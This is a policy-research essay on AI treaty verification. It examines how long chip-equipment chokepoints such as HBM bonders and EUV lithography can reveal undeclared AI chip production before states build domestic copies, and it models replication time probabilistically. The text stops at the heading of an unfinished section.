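# Time-to-indigenization and AI treaty verification: how long chip-equipment chokepoints last and how to plan for their erosion

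## How equipment suppliers can help verify an AI treaty

Time-to-indigenization is the time a state needs to replace a piece of foreign equipment with one it makes itself. It matters for proposed treaties on advanced AI because those treaties depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. Only a few companies sell some of the machines that make the chips, and while that remains true, their sales records can help reveal a secret chip factory. A state that learns to build the machines itself can equip such a factory without appearing in those records.

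A chokepoint is a step or tool that only a few suppliers can provide. Most writing about chokepoints concerns export controls, where one government tries to hold another back. Parties to a treaty would instead want to know whether anyone is cheating, which is easier to check when only a few suppliers' output has to be counted. No government has signed such a treaty, and the detailed drafts come from researchers.

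### Why treaty proposals track chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the full text of a draft treaty. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training). Inspectors can't count these operations from outside a building, but they can count the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier training requires. Under the draft, states would therefore locate existing chips, track each new one from the factory to a data center, and monitor what it is used for there. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the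 banned threshold.

Ordinary electronics are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model without them would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no state could arrange in secret.

Inspectors could also search for the data centers directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips instead, partly because new training methods let many small sites work as one large one, and partly because hidden sites may be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

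Tracking chips also has gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Those chips came from known factories, so someone could notice a shortfall by checking against production figures. An undeclared factory would have no known production figures to check against. Making AI chips at a site, or in a quantity, that a party has not reported is called undeclared production.

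### Memory stacks, packaging and bonders

An AI chip sold as a single product contains several pieces of silicon. The processor die does the arithmetic, but it stands idle unless data reach it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking several memory dies and placing the stack right next to the processor. The steps that join these pieces are called advanced packaging. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks memory capacity, yield and packaging as equal in importance to the processor die itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, to eight HBM stacks on a silicon interposer, a slab that carries the wiring between them, according to Tom's Hardware.

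Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM for such chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging. HBM stacks are hard to build because they require ultra-thin dies, vertical connections through the silicon, and very closely spaced joints between layers (TechInsights, *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout*, 2026).

A machine called a bonder makes those joints. A thermocompression bonder sets one die on another and joins them at small metal bumps with heat and pressure. A hybrid bonder joins flat copper and insulator surfaces directly, without bumps, so the connections can sit closer together.

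The bonder industry is small. The South Korean firm Hanmi earned 71.2% of revenue from thermocompression bonders for HBM in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year*. SEMES had 13.1%, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6% each, which leaves under 5% for everyone else. Hanmi announced these figures itself, citing a TechInsights market report. One of the remaining firms, Hanwha Semitech, is still significant because it supplies SK hynix, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). TrendForce also reports that the Dutch firm Besi and ASMPT are among the leaders in hybrid bonding, that Hanwha is preparing a second-generation machine, and that LG reportedly plans mass production by 2028.

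Tracking HBM bonders would be a far smaller job for inspectors than tracking AI chips. MarketPublishers, in the blurb for a market report, puts 2024 sales of the bonders at 152 machines at about $1.2 million each. That is a weak source, but the order of magnitude looks right because Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million in nine months of 2025 would buy about 200 machines at that price. So the industry ships a few hundred bonders a year, while Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

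### The inference from sales records

The reasoning runs as follows, with the bonder as the example.

1. Nobody can stack HBM in quantity without a bonder, and only a few firms build bonders that do the job.
2. Those firms report every sale to the treaty's inspectors, with a serial number and the name of the buyer.
3. The inspectors find each reported bonder at a declared factory and keep checking that it stays there.
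4. A state that wants to stack HBM at an undeclared site therefore needs a bonder that is missing from the records.
5. If the inspectors have good reason to believe that no such bonder exists, they have equally good reason to believe that nobody is stacking HBM at an undeclared site.

The same argument works for other chokepoints, such as the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits and that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. It has limits, because a declared factory can make more than it reports using bonders that are all in the records, and a chip designer might find a way to do without HBM.

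An early proposal to use equipment suppliers for verification appears in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The appendix describes a treaty whose parties report their AI chips and chip-making machines to an international body, then considers how they might cheat. To detect a secret chip factory, it proposes that states look for construction with satellites and other intelligence, monitor suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines or materials, and resolve doubts through challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. To detect undeclared machines inside a declared factory, it adds inspections of the factory, monitoring of its purchases, and checks on what passes through its gates. It also suggests video monitoring of the most centralized suppliers. To catch under-reporting, it proposes putting instruments on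 the machines themselves.

Baker's scheme rests on the principle that parties cannot produce chips in secret if they report truthfully on every site with chip-making machines, every machine at those sites and what the machines produce. Baker counted at least five layers of defense against hiding large numbers of chips, and tentatively judged the whole system highly reliable. Each layer is a largely independent way of checking that parties comply, such as factory inspections or chip registers. Baker meant the scheme to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, and did not offer it as a policy suggestion.

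The history of nuclear inspections also shows why supplier records are attractive. Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips. Sales records help inspectors find undeclared sites because they can start with a machine and trace where it went, without already suspecting a particular building.

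Supplier records are also useful because the supplier is usually in a different country from the buyer under suspicion. A Chinese memory maker cannot edit Hanmi's order book in South Korea, for example. Once a state makes its own bonders, the verifier loses that independent source. The new toolmaker may file reports, and they may be true, but the verifier is then relying on the word of the state it is trying to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in customs data on chips, which a state can avoid by manufacturing locally. In what follows, "erosion" means the loss of a layer's power to reveal violations as tools appear outside the records it relies on.

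### Denial and observation

A government can use a chokepoint to deny a state a tool or to observe who has it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does both in a single article, which bars parties from selling or transferring equipment for making AI chips unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Transfers between parties need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, and transfers to non-parties face a presumption of refusal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) instead lists equipment restrictions as one measure and surveillance and inspection of chip factories as another.

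Tracking where chip-making equipment is gets much less attention than controlling its export. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight treaty proposals into categories. Two of the eight proposals include export controls on factory equipment, but none of the categories covers recording the equipment's location. They conclude that tracking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on factories as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They don't consider this urgent because, in their view, a covert factory cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to in the coming years. That is a fair point about complete factories that start from bare wafers, but it is less reassuring about a state that already has declared factories for most of the steps and needs to hide only one or two steps.

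A bad copy of a tool affects the two uses very differently. Denial is meant to preserve a commercial and strategic advantage. McGuire (2025) told the US Congress that American competitiveness in several fields depends on keeping the lead in advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) counts the controls on EUV machines as a success because China has no EUV machines and Huawei's chip output is a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. A slow, unreliable domestic tool does little to change that advantage. When China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was testing a lithography machine from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) said that such tools take years to become commercially viable.

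All of this may be right, but it would not reassure a treaty inspector much. Once a domestically built machine works, even with a poor yield, it can make chips without appearing in any foreign supplier's sales records. And a violator does not need to compete with Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. Even if we assume, very pessimistically, that each chip does a tenth of the work of an H100, that is 75,000 H100-equivalents. On the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft, 1,000 H100s would cross the banned training threshold in under two weeks, if they worked together as efficiently as 16 do. A secret production line with a small fraction of Huawei's output would therefore be enough for a serious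 violation.

A tool can be far from commercially viable and still be useful to a violator, though a bonder that ruins nearly every stack would not be. Forecasts of when Chinese tools will be competitive will therefore tend to overstate how long observation through equipment suppliers lasts.

Observation also does not require suppliers to refuse sales. A supplier can ship a bonder to a treaty party and give inspectors the information they need by recording where it went.

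### What the records miss from the first day

Even if no one copied the equipment, a treaty's records would start with gaps. The largest is probably the equipment that suppliers have already delivered. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometer chips to lithography machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before restrictions took effect. Chinese firms may be building up a similar stock of bonders. TrendForce (2025), citing the Korean outlet Money Today, reported rising bonder orders from China as its memory makers scaled up production of HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

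Inspectors can use suppliers' old invoices to find the model, buyer and date of each sale, but not where the machine is now. A treaty would therefore need an opening inventory, which will get longer with every year that passes without a treaty. Parties would declare the tools they hold, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the suppliers' books.

Resales are harder to reconstruct because the manufacturer may not be involved. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), summarizing a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese prototype EUV machine built with parts from older ASML machines. SlashGear's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Could Close The Gap In AI Race* adds that the buyers often concealed their identities and got such parts at auctions or on second-hand markets. A machine that its owner has written off can therefore still supply parts for a new one.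 Baker's scheme allows for this by having inspectors watch the destruction of chip-making machines as well as chips.

Factories can also buy tools for one product and use them for another. Chinese chipmakers are repurposing the older-generation lithography machines discussed in the American Enterprise Institute's paper to make AI chips. Bonders also have several markets. Wang (2026) reports in *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* that Hanmi has launched a flip-chip bonder for packaging AI processors, which it hopes to sell to chip manufacturers and contract packaging firms around the world. Hanmi is also preparing bonders for high-bandwidth flash, a different kind of stacked memory, with first deliveries due in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce. If the treaty covers only bonders sold for HBM, a buyer can get around it by saying the machine is for another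 product, but covering every bonder that could be used for HBM would require inspectors to track many more machines, most of them used for work the treaty doesn't concern.

Inspectors could narrow all of these gaps with enough patience, because the original sale of each machine was recorded. Domestic copies have no such record, and work to build them is under way. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* that memory makers and foundries worldwide rely on Hanmi's machines. By October, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that China's largest equipment makers were buying into the next bonding technology, and that analysts cited US export controls as a reason. Treaty designers therefore have to decide how to use a check that works today, may last only three to seven years, and could fail without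 anyone outside the copying state noticing.

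## Defining and estimating replication time

Replication time runs from the start of a serious copying program until a domestic tool performs acceptably on a production line. Forecasters often measure to a different end point, so their estimates for the same class of machine can differ by a decade or more. In July 2026, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These machines shine light through a layer of water to print finer patterns and are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), published the same day, gave 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine for 7-nanometer chips. Both can be right because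 a toolmaker can ship a machine long before it makes advanced chips well.

### Four milestones

It helps to separate four milestones: a working prototype, acceptance on a production line, supply in volume, and independence from foreign parts.

A working prototype performs the tool's basic function, perhaps only in a laboratory. China's prototype EUV machine can generate EUV light but has yet to produce a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Some prototypes go years without becoming commercial products. SMEE, historically China's leading lithography company, had a prototype 90-nanometer machine in 2011 but has not sold it commercially since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

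A tool has been accepted on a production line when the factory's engineers rely on it for real work. Aishengna's machines haven't reached that point, because the chipmakers still have to validate them. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that a toolmaker needs years of testing and buyer feedback to reach the yield and speed that chipmakers demand. Chinese toolmakers have struggled to find buyers willing to help. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese semiconductor executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

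Supply in volume means that the toolmaker can build many machines that all run reliably. Aishengna reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). JP Morgan analysts replied that having a handful of tools differs from having tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, where yield and reliability over thousands of wafer runs matter. Chipmakers similarly usually begin with small quantities, which they call risk production, and scale up after refining the process (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023).

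Independence from foreign parts often takes the longest to achieve. China's EUV prototype still relies on salvaged ASML parts, and James estimates Chinese suppliers' share of the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need at under 1%. A state can use a domestic tool long before it solves such problems. Foreign parts suppliers may still notice signs of the tool, but it won't appear in foreign toolmakers' sales records.

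### Why verification turns on line acceptance

Checking sales records no longer works once a state can equip an undeclared site with working domestic bonders. Acceptance on a production line is the milestone closest to that point, because a violator doesn't need hundreds of machines, a profit or an all-domestic parts list.

A rough calculation shows that a bonder too unreliable for a commercial memory maker could still supply a treaty violator. An H100 carries up to six stacks of HBM, so a cluster of 1,000, already enough for a serious violation, needs about 6,000 working stacks. Suppose each stack has eight memory dies, and a crude domestic bonder makes each joint correctly 90% of the time. A stack works only if all eight joints do, which happens 0.9^8, or 43%, of the time. The violator would have to start about 14,000 stacks and throw away more than half of them, along with the some 64,000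 memory dies inside. Even at one minute per joint, a single machine running day and night would finish the job in about eleven weeks.

This tolerance has a limit. If the bonder made only 60% of joints correctly, fewer than 2 stacks in 100 would survive, and the same machine would need more than five years. "Acceptable work" is therefore a real requirement, but a much lower one than a commercial buyer would set. A desperate state might even use a good prototype in production, in which case line acceptance would be a slightly late warning.

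AI Futures Project forecasts when tools will reach large-scale commercial use because its subject is how much computing power China will have. A tool can be usable long before that. The project says one could call ASML's EUV tools "pre-commercial" from 2006 until 2019.

The definition also has to specify what the copied machine must be able to make. A lithography machine that makes 28-nanometer chips doesn't count as a copy for treaty purposes if the violation requires 7-nanometer chips. Similarly, a bonder that can stack an old generation of HBM may fail on the newest, which has more layers and more closely spaced joints. Since a violator could build AI chips with older memory, treaty designers should probably base the estimate on the oldest generation that would still make a dangerous chip.

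### The status of the three-to-seven-year range

The range of three to seven years for copying a bonder is a working assumption, not drawn from a published estimate. Verification proposals tend to describe replication time without numbers, in terms that could fit a check lasting three years or fifteen. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the chip supply chain "is unlikely to disperse in the coming years". Scher and colleagues call it "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they note that China has an emerging domestic chain.

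Most numerical forecasts concern lithography. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years and thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. AI Futures Project is more skeptical, using the mid-2030s as its anchor estimate for commercial-scale DUV machines and the late 2030s for EUV machines. An immersion DUV machine costs nearly $90 million, while an HBM bonder costs roughly $1.2 million. Price is a crude guide to difficulty, but this gap gives some reason to expect that a bonder would be quicker to copy.

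Replication may take less than three years. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said China will be more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, told The Cipher Brief that this was not credible for leading-edge chips but might be achievable for older components and packaging. Rasser didn't say whether packaging includes stacking HBM. If it does, a skeptic of China's timetable accepts that China might succeed in a time near or below the bottom of the range.

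### The chance that the check still works

A single number for replication time hides the risk that matters, which is that the copy comes early. A probability distribution brings it out. Let T be the time from the start of the program until a production-ready copy exists. The survival function S(t) is the chance that no such copy exists by year t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

S(t) starts at 1 and falls towards zero over time. The chance that the copy exists by year t is 1 − S(t).

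To turn the range into a curve, suppose there is a 10% chance that the program succeeds within three years and a 90% chance that it succeeds within seven. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of T follows a bell curve, is a convenient choice because T can't be negative and a program is more likely to run very late than very early. The logarithms of 3 and 7 are 1.10 and 1.95, so the bell curve is centered at their midpoint, 1.52, and has a standard deviation of 0.33. The median replication time is then about 4.6 years and the mean about 4.8.

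| Years since the program began | Chance that a copy exists | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 79% | 21% |
| 7 | 90% | 10% |

The check is very reliable for two years and then quickly loses reliability. The chance that a copy exists rises from one in ten to six in ten between the third and fifth years.

### When did the program start?

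Year zero in that table is the day the copying program begins. The program may already be well under way when the treaty is signed.

Suppose it started three years before signature and has not yet succeeded. The relevant figure is the chance of success by year five, given no success by year three:

1 − S(5)/S(3) = 1 − 0.396/0.90 ≈ 56%

So the chance that a copy appears within the treaty's first two years is about 56%, compared with 0.6% under the naive reading. The table below repeats the calculation for programs of other ages and also shows how long after signature it takes for the chance of a copy to reach 10%.

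| Age of the program at signature, with no success yet | Chance of a copy within two years | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.6% | 3 years |
| 1 year | 10% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 34% | 1 year |
| 3 years | 56% | 5 months |
| 4 years | 69% | 3 months |

Even this assumes that somebody knows the program has not succeeded. If inspectors can't tell, the chance that a copy exists two years into the treaty is the full 60% for year five, and there is a 10% chance that the check had already failed when the treaty was signed.

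Chinese firms have probably already begun replicating bonders. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing are extending their etching, deposition and polishing technology into hybrid bonding, wafer thinning and other packaging tools. A month later, Hsiao reported that toolmakers were buying into the technology. If serious work began then, the program would be three years old by the time of a treaty signed in late 2029, or older if the businesses the toolmakers bought into had already made progress.

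The start date is a matter of judgment, and it can affect a forecast as much as anything else. AI Futures Project adds 23 years to the year China began, because the world's chip industry took that long to get from the first commercial EUV consortium to 5-nanometer production. The result is 2038 if China began in 2015, when it published the Made in China 2025 industrial plan, and 2044 if it began in 2021, when Huawei took a central role.

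Aishengna is a harder case because outsiders learned about it so late. Corporate records date the company to August 2023, with 7 billion yuan of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, according to The Straits Times. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations. In July 2026, after production had begun, Reuters became the first to name it as the maker of the new machines. Measuring replication time from that report would put the start almost three years late, and perhaps much more, because Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE, which dates from 2002.

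### Building an estimate

A designer can start from similar past cases, adjust for what experts know about the particular tool, and update the estimate each year as signs of progress appear.

There are few close precedents. AI Futures Project uses ASML as its only past case, because ASML alone has commercialised EUV lithography and it holds 98.7% of the market for immersion machines. The project estimates dates in two ways. The first adds the industry's development time to the date China's effort began. The second matches China's current machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took from there. For EUV, the second method rates China's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometer production. This gives 2037 to 2039. For DUV machines capable of 7-nanometer production, the first method gives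 2032 to 2038 and the second gives 2033 to 2036.

Both calculations rest on ASML's history, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. ASML also had to invent the technology, and a Chinese team copying it can skip some of the steps that took. For example, ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. AI Futures Project lists other reasons to expect faster progress, such as espionage, hiring ASML's former staff, state money and help from AI. But ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led their fields, while China's equivalents have less experience. AI Futures Project leaves the size of these adjustments open, which seems fair.

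A broader set of cases can mislead if the tools in it differ in difficulty. TechInsights' *Can China build an indigenous Supply Chain?* describes a 2015 meeting at which executives of a large Dutch technology firm asked the writer whether China could produce competitors in chip equipment by 2020 or 2025. The writer answered that it was possible but not in the foreseeable future, because Taiwan and South Korea had become leaders in making chips but not in making the equipment. That answer has held up well for lithography but less well for other tools. By 2024, Chinese firms had 11% of the world market for dry etching tools and 10% for one kind of deposition tool, according to a later CSET analysis of sales between 2019 and 2024. A designer interested in bonders should therefore look for precedents among tools of similar difficulty, even if a different state did the copying.

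Experts can help with that comparison if they are asked the right question. AI Futures Project criticises a 2021 CSET survey of seven experts for asking when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, a vague milestone that comes much later than the one a verifier needs. It also criticises a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about a "fully functional" EUV machine, since a single prototype might satisfy it. In another survey, UBS asked about a market breakthrough, which a violator doesn't need. Only 3% of respondents expected Chinese toolmakers to achieve one in critical equipment within three years, though 97% expected one in non-critical equipment, according to *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS).

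A better question for a treaty would be: "By what date is there a one-in-ten chance that bonders made in this state will have produced 1,000 working HBM stacks in a month, at any cost and with any foreign parts?" The expert should then give dates for a five-in-ten and nine-in-ten chance. The early date should come first because it is the one the treaty's designer will use.

Signs from the program itself can then move the estimate. The earlier CSET paper names five things that speed up copying, and outsiders can watch for each of them:

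- access to specialised components
- government subsidies
- designs and other explicit knowledge, from reverse engineering or theft
- engineers who bring know-how from foreign toolmakers
- chip factories that test the tool and report its faults

These signals are not equally informative. Subsidies are easy to see, but CSET thought China's toolmakers probably had more money on offer than they could use well. A patent shows only that somebody is working on the problem, though UBS treats a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers as a sign of maturity. AI Futures Project considers the use of domestic machines on real wafers in chip factories the most valuable signal. The equivalent for HBM would be a Chinese memory maker putting domestic bonders on its production line. Once that kind of testing starts, the original range of three to seven years is out of date, and the designer should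 instead estimate how long the testing will take.

### Hidden successes, abandoned programs and publicity

Hidden successes make copying look slower than it is. China's market share in tools for bonding and packaging chips fell between 2019 and 2024, but CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation, and that its data leave out tools that a conglomerate develops solely for its own use. A treaty inspector would worry about a bonder that a Huawei affiliate built for Huawei's own factories, but those figures would omit it.

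Memory may show how this could look from outside. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming a source, although no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. A product can therefore reach the market before outsiders know who made it or with what equipment. Huawei could be drawing on old stock or on a supplier with foreign machines, so the shipments don't show that anyone has copied a bonder.

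Arms control gives a sense of the delay. Baker recounts that the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. In the lognormal example, 60% of copying programs would have succeeded within five years. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. A bonder could be even harder to identify because it can be tested indoors.

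Omitting abandoned and unfinished programs causes the opposite error, because an average based only on tools that states have successfully copied is too short. Suppose three programs succeeded after four, five and six years, and two others are still running after eight. The median is five years if researchers drop the unfinished programs, but six if they count them as "more than eight years", which is the standard approach in survival analysis. SMEE's 90-nanometer machine belongs in such a dataset as a program that has gone at least 15 years since its prototype without reaching the market.

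Researchers should also ask why a program stopped. SMEE earned about $50 million from another lithography machine in the early 2010s, then discontinued it for lack of interest. Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from abroad at the time. A state that wanted the tool for a secret factory would have had a reason to continue, so this program is weak evidence of how long a determined effort takes.

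Publicity can make an estimate of replication time too short or too long. Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC, said he had once thought China needed at least ten years to solve its equipment problem, and then announced that it would reach basic self-sufficiency after two, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer*. Yin sells such equipment, and "basic" covered only tools for older chips. The government's target for working chips from its EUV prototype is 2028, though TrendForce reports that many observers find 2030 more realistic. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28-nanometer machine, then promptly deleted the post.

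Taking such announcements at face value makes copying look faster than it is. Under a treaty, however, a government that now wants to impress investors and discourage export controls might prefer other states to think that its bonders don't work. Treaty designers who have learned to adjust Chinese claims of success downward should not do the same with Chinese reports of little progress, which may already understate what China can do.

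### Which percentile to plan with

A cautious designer should plan with the 10th percentile of the time remaining after signature. In the example, that is three years if the program starts on the day of signature and five months if it started three years earlier. If no other layer would catch the violation, even a 10% risk is probably too high. The 5th percentile for a new program is about 2.7 years.

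The mean of 4.8 years is a bad guide to how long a treaty can rely on sales records. There is a 57% chance that the copy exists by then, so the check would more likely than not have already failed. If the copy arrives earlier than planned, the parties may miss a secret chip factory, whereas a late arrival only means that they paid for other inspections sooner than they needed to.

Late outcomes also distort the mean. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the program never succeeds, and the lognormal curve describes the rest. The mean becomes infinite, but the check is still at risk, with a 48% chance of a copy by year five. The 10th percentile barely moves, from 3.0 years to 3.1.

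The 10th percentile has its own weakness, because it depends on how much of the uncertainty the range covers, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If three to seven years covers only the middle half of the possibilities, the median stays at 4.6 years, but the 10th percentile drops to about two years and the chance of a copy by year two rises from 0.6% to about 9%. If the range is only an assumption, a designer would be unwise to count on even the first two years being safe.

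## How long controlled tools have taken to copy

The record of copied tools only partly supports a range of three to seven years. China has worked on lithography machines for far longer than seven years, and its chipmakers still don't rely on Chinese-made ones. Small teams of engineers have built prototype gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in a year or two. Bonders probably fall between the two. It's unclear when the Chinese bonder programs started, so their replication time is hard to calculate, but at least one Chinese bonder has already reached a customer.

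### What the aggregate figures measure

News reports often describe China's progress with a single percentage. Chinese-made equipment made up about 35% of the tools installed at chip factories in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). YMTC, a flash memory maker, is aiming for 70% domestic tools, though its advanced products still depend on foreign tools (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

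The 35% almost certainly describes newly installed tools, not all tools in the factories. If 25 of every 100 tools were Chinese at the start of the year, the factories would need to add about 15 more to reach 35%, even if they bought only Chinese tools. But they were also buying heavily from abroad. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) puts Chinese firms' purchases from the five top US and allied toolmakers at $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

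A share of tools also differs from a share of spending. Suppose a factory buys nine ordinary tools at $3 million each and one immersion lithography machine at $90 million. If Chinese firms supply four of the ordinary tools, they have 40% of the tools but about 10% of the sales. China's share of sales will therefore tend to be lower than its share of tools as long as it imports the most expensive machines.

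We can't tell from either percentage whether China has copied a bonder. YMTC could reach 70% without a single domestic bonder or lithography machine, because the percentage is an average across many kinds of tool. Missing a domestic bonder that does exist is a more dangerous error for a treaty. If Chinese factories installed 5,000 tools in a year and ten were domestic bonders, those ten would add 0.2 percentage points to the domestic share. Nobody would notice that, but one machine was enough in the previous section's rough calculation for a crude bonder. The count may also leave out bonders if it covers the factories that process wafers but not the plants that package chips.

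The rising average mostly reflects tools that China learned to make some time ago, such as etching tools, which carve patterns into a wafer, and deposition tools, which lay thin films on it. Chinese firms had roughly a tenth of the world market for some of these tools in 2024. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the US firm KLA in etching and deposition. This is a modest achievement because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, but China is still much further behind in lithography, where it makes about five machines a year to ASML's 130.

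Etching and deposition tools show that China can copy difficult equipment. They would also be good precedents for bonders, but no one can date the start of the work, so they don't give a usable duration. In 2015 the TechInsights writer mentioned earlier saw no serious Chinese competitors coming in the foreseeable future. If serious work began that year, line acceptance took well under nine years, because a toolmaker has to satisfy its first customer long before it wins a tenth of the world market. If the firms had already been working on the tools for a decade, it could have taken much longer.

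### Chinese bonders in late 2026

The best evidence on bonders comes from Naura, China's largest toolmaker. Its latest half-year report announced two hybrid bonders, according to 박. One joins whole wafers together. The other places individual dies on a wafer, which lets a manufacturer discard bad dies before stacking them. Naura said this second machine had reached the application stage at a customer.

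That phrase could mean either a trial or real production. Naura is also describing its own product to investors, so the claim deserves some skepticism. But even a trial would put the machine well past the laboratory prototype and close to line acceptance, the milestone that matters most for verification. It also means that work on the bonder began before the autumn 2026 wave of acquisitions, possibly several years before.

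A bonder is useless for making HBM without the tools for the steps around it. The same article by 박 shows Chinese firms at quite different points with these:

- Hwatsing has supplied polishing tools to the HBM production line of a major Chinese memory maker.
- Hwatsing also shipped its first new machine for thinning advanced memory wafers in the first half of 2026.
- AMEC has a tool for cutting wafers into dies in verification at a major Chinese customer.
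- Naura launched equipment in 2026 that fills the vertical holes through a die with copper.
- AMEC only began developing a tool to deposit the metal layer under the joints in the first half of 2026.

Chinese firms can move into packaging quickly because it increasingly uses techniques they already know. For example, hybrid bonding needs extremely flat surfaces, and Hwatsing's main business is polishing. By contrast, SMEE had no successful related product to build on in lithography. Familiarity with the techniques may also explain why the most visible Chinese effort is in hybrid bonding, even though the bonders Hanmi sells for HBM are thermocompression machines. The distinction hardly matters for a treaty, because either kind of bonder could stack memory at an undeclared site.

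Chinese toolmakers are also acquiring technology by buying other companies, and not only in hybrid bonding, which Hsiao covered. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) describes a broader round of acquisitions and fundraising, driven by AI investment, new memory factories and the replacement of imports. Acquisitions can make copying look faster than it was. If a large toolmaker buys a small firm that has spent six years developing a bonder, and ships the bonder a year later, the replication time is seven years, though the buyer's own records would cover only one.

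AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging within five years, through its own research and acquisitions. This is a corporate goal, and AMEC already sells some of the tools it covers. Still, the company evidently thinks five years is a sensible period for most of this equipment, which is in the middle of the range. AMEC's deposition tool will be a useful test because it is one of the few Chinese packaging tools with a public start date. Researchers can measure the time from early 2026 until a factory accepts it.

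### From owning tools to producing in volume

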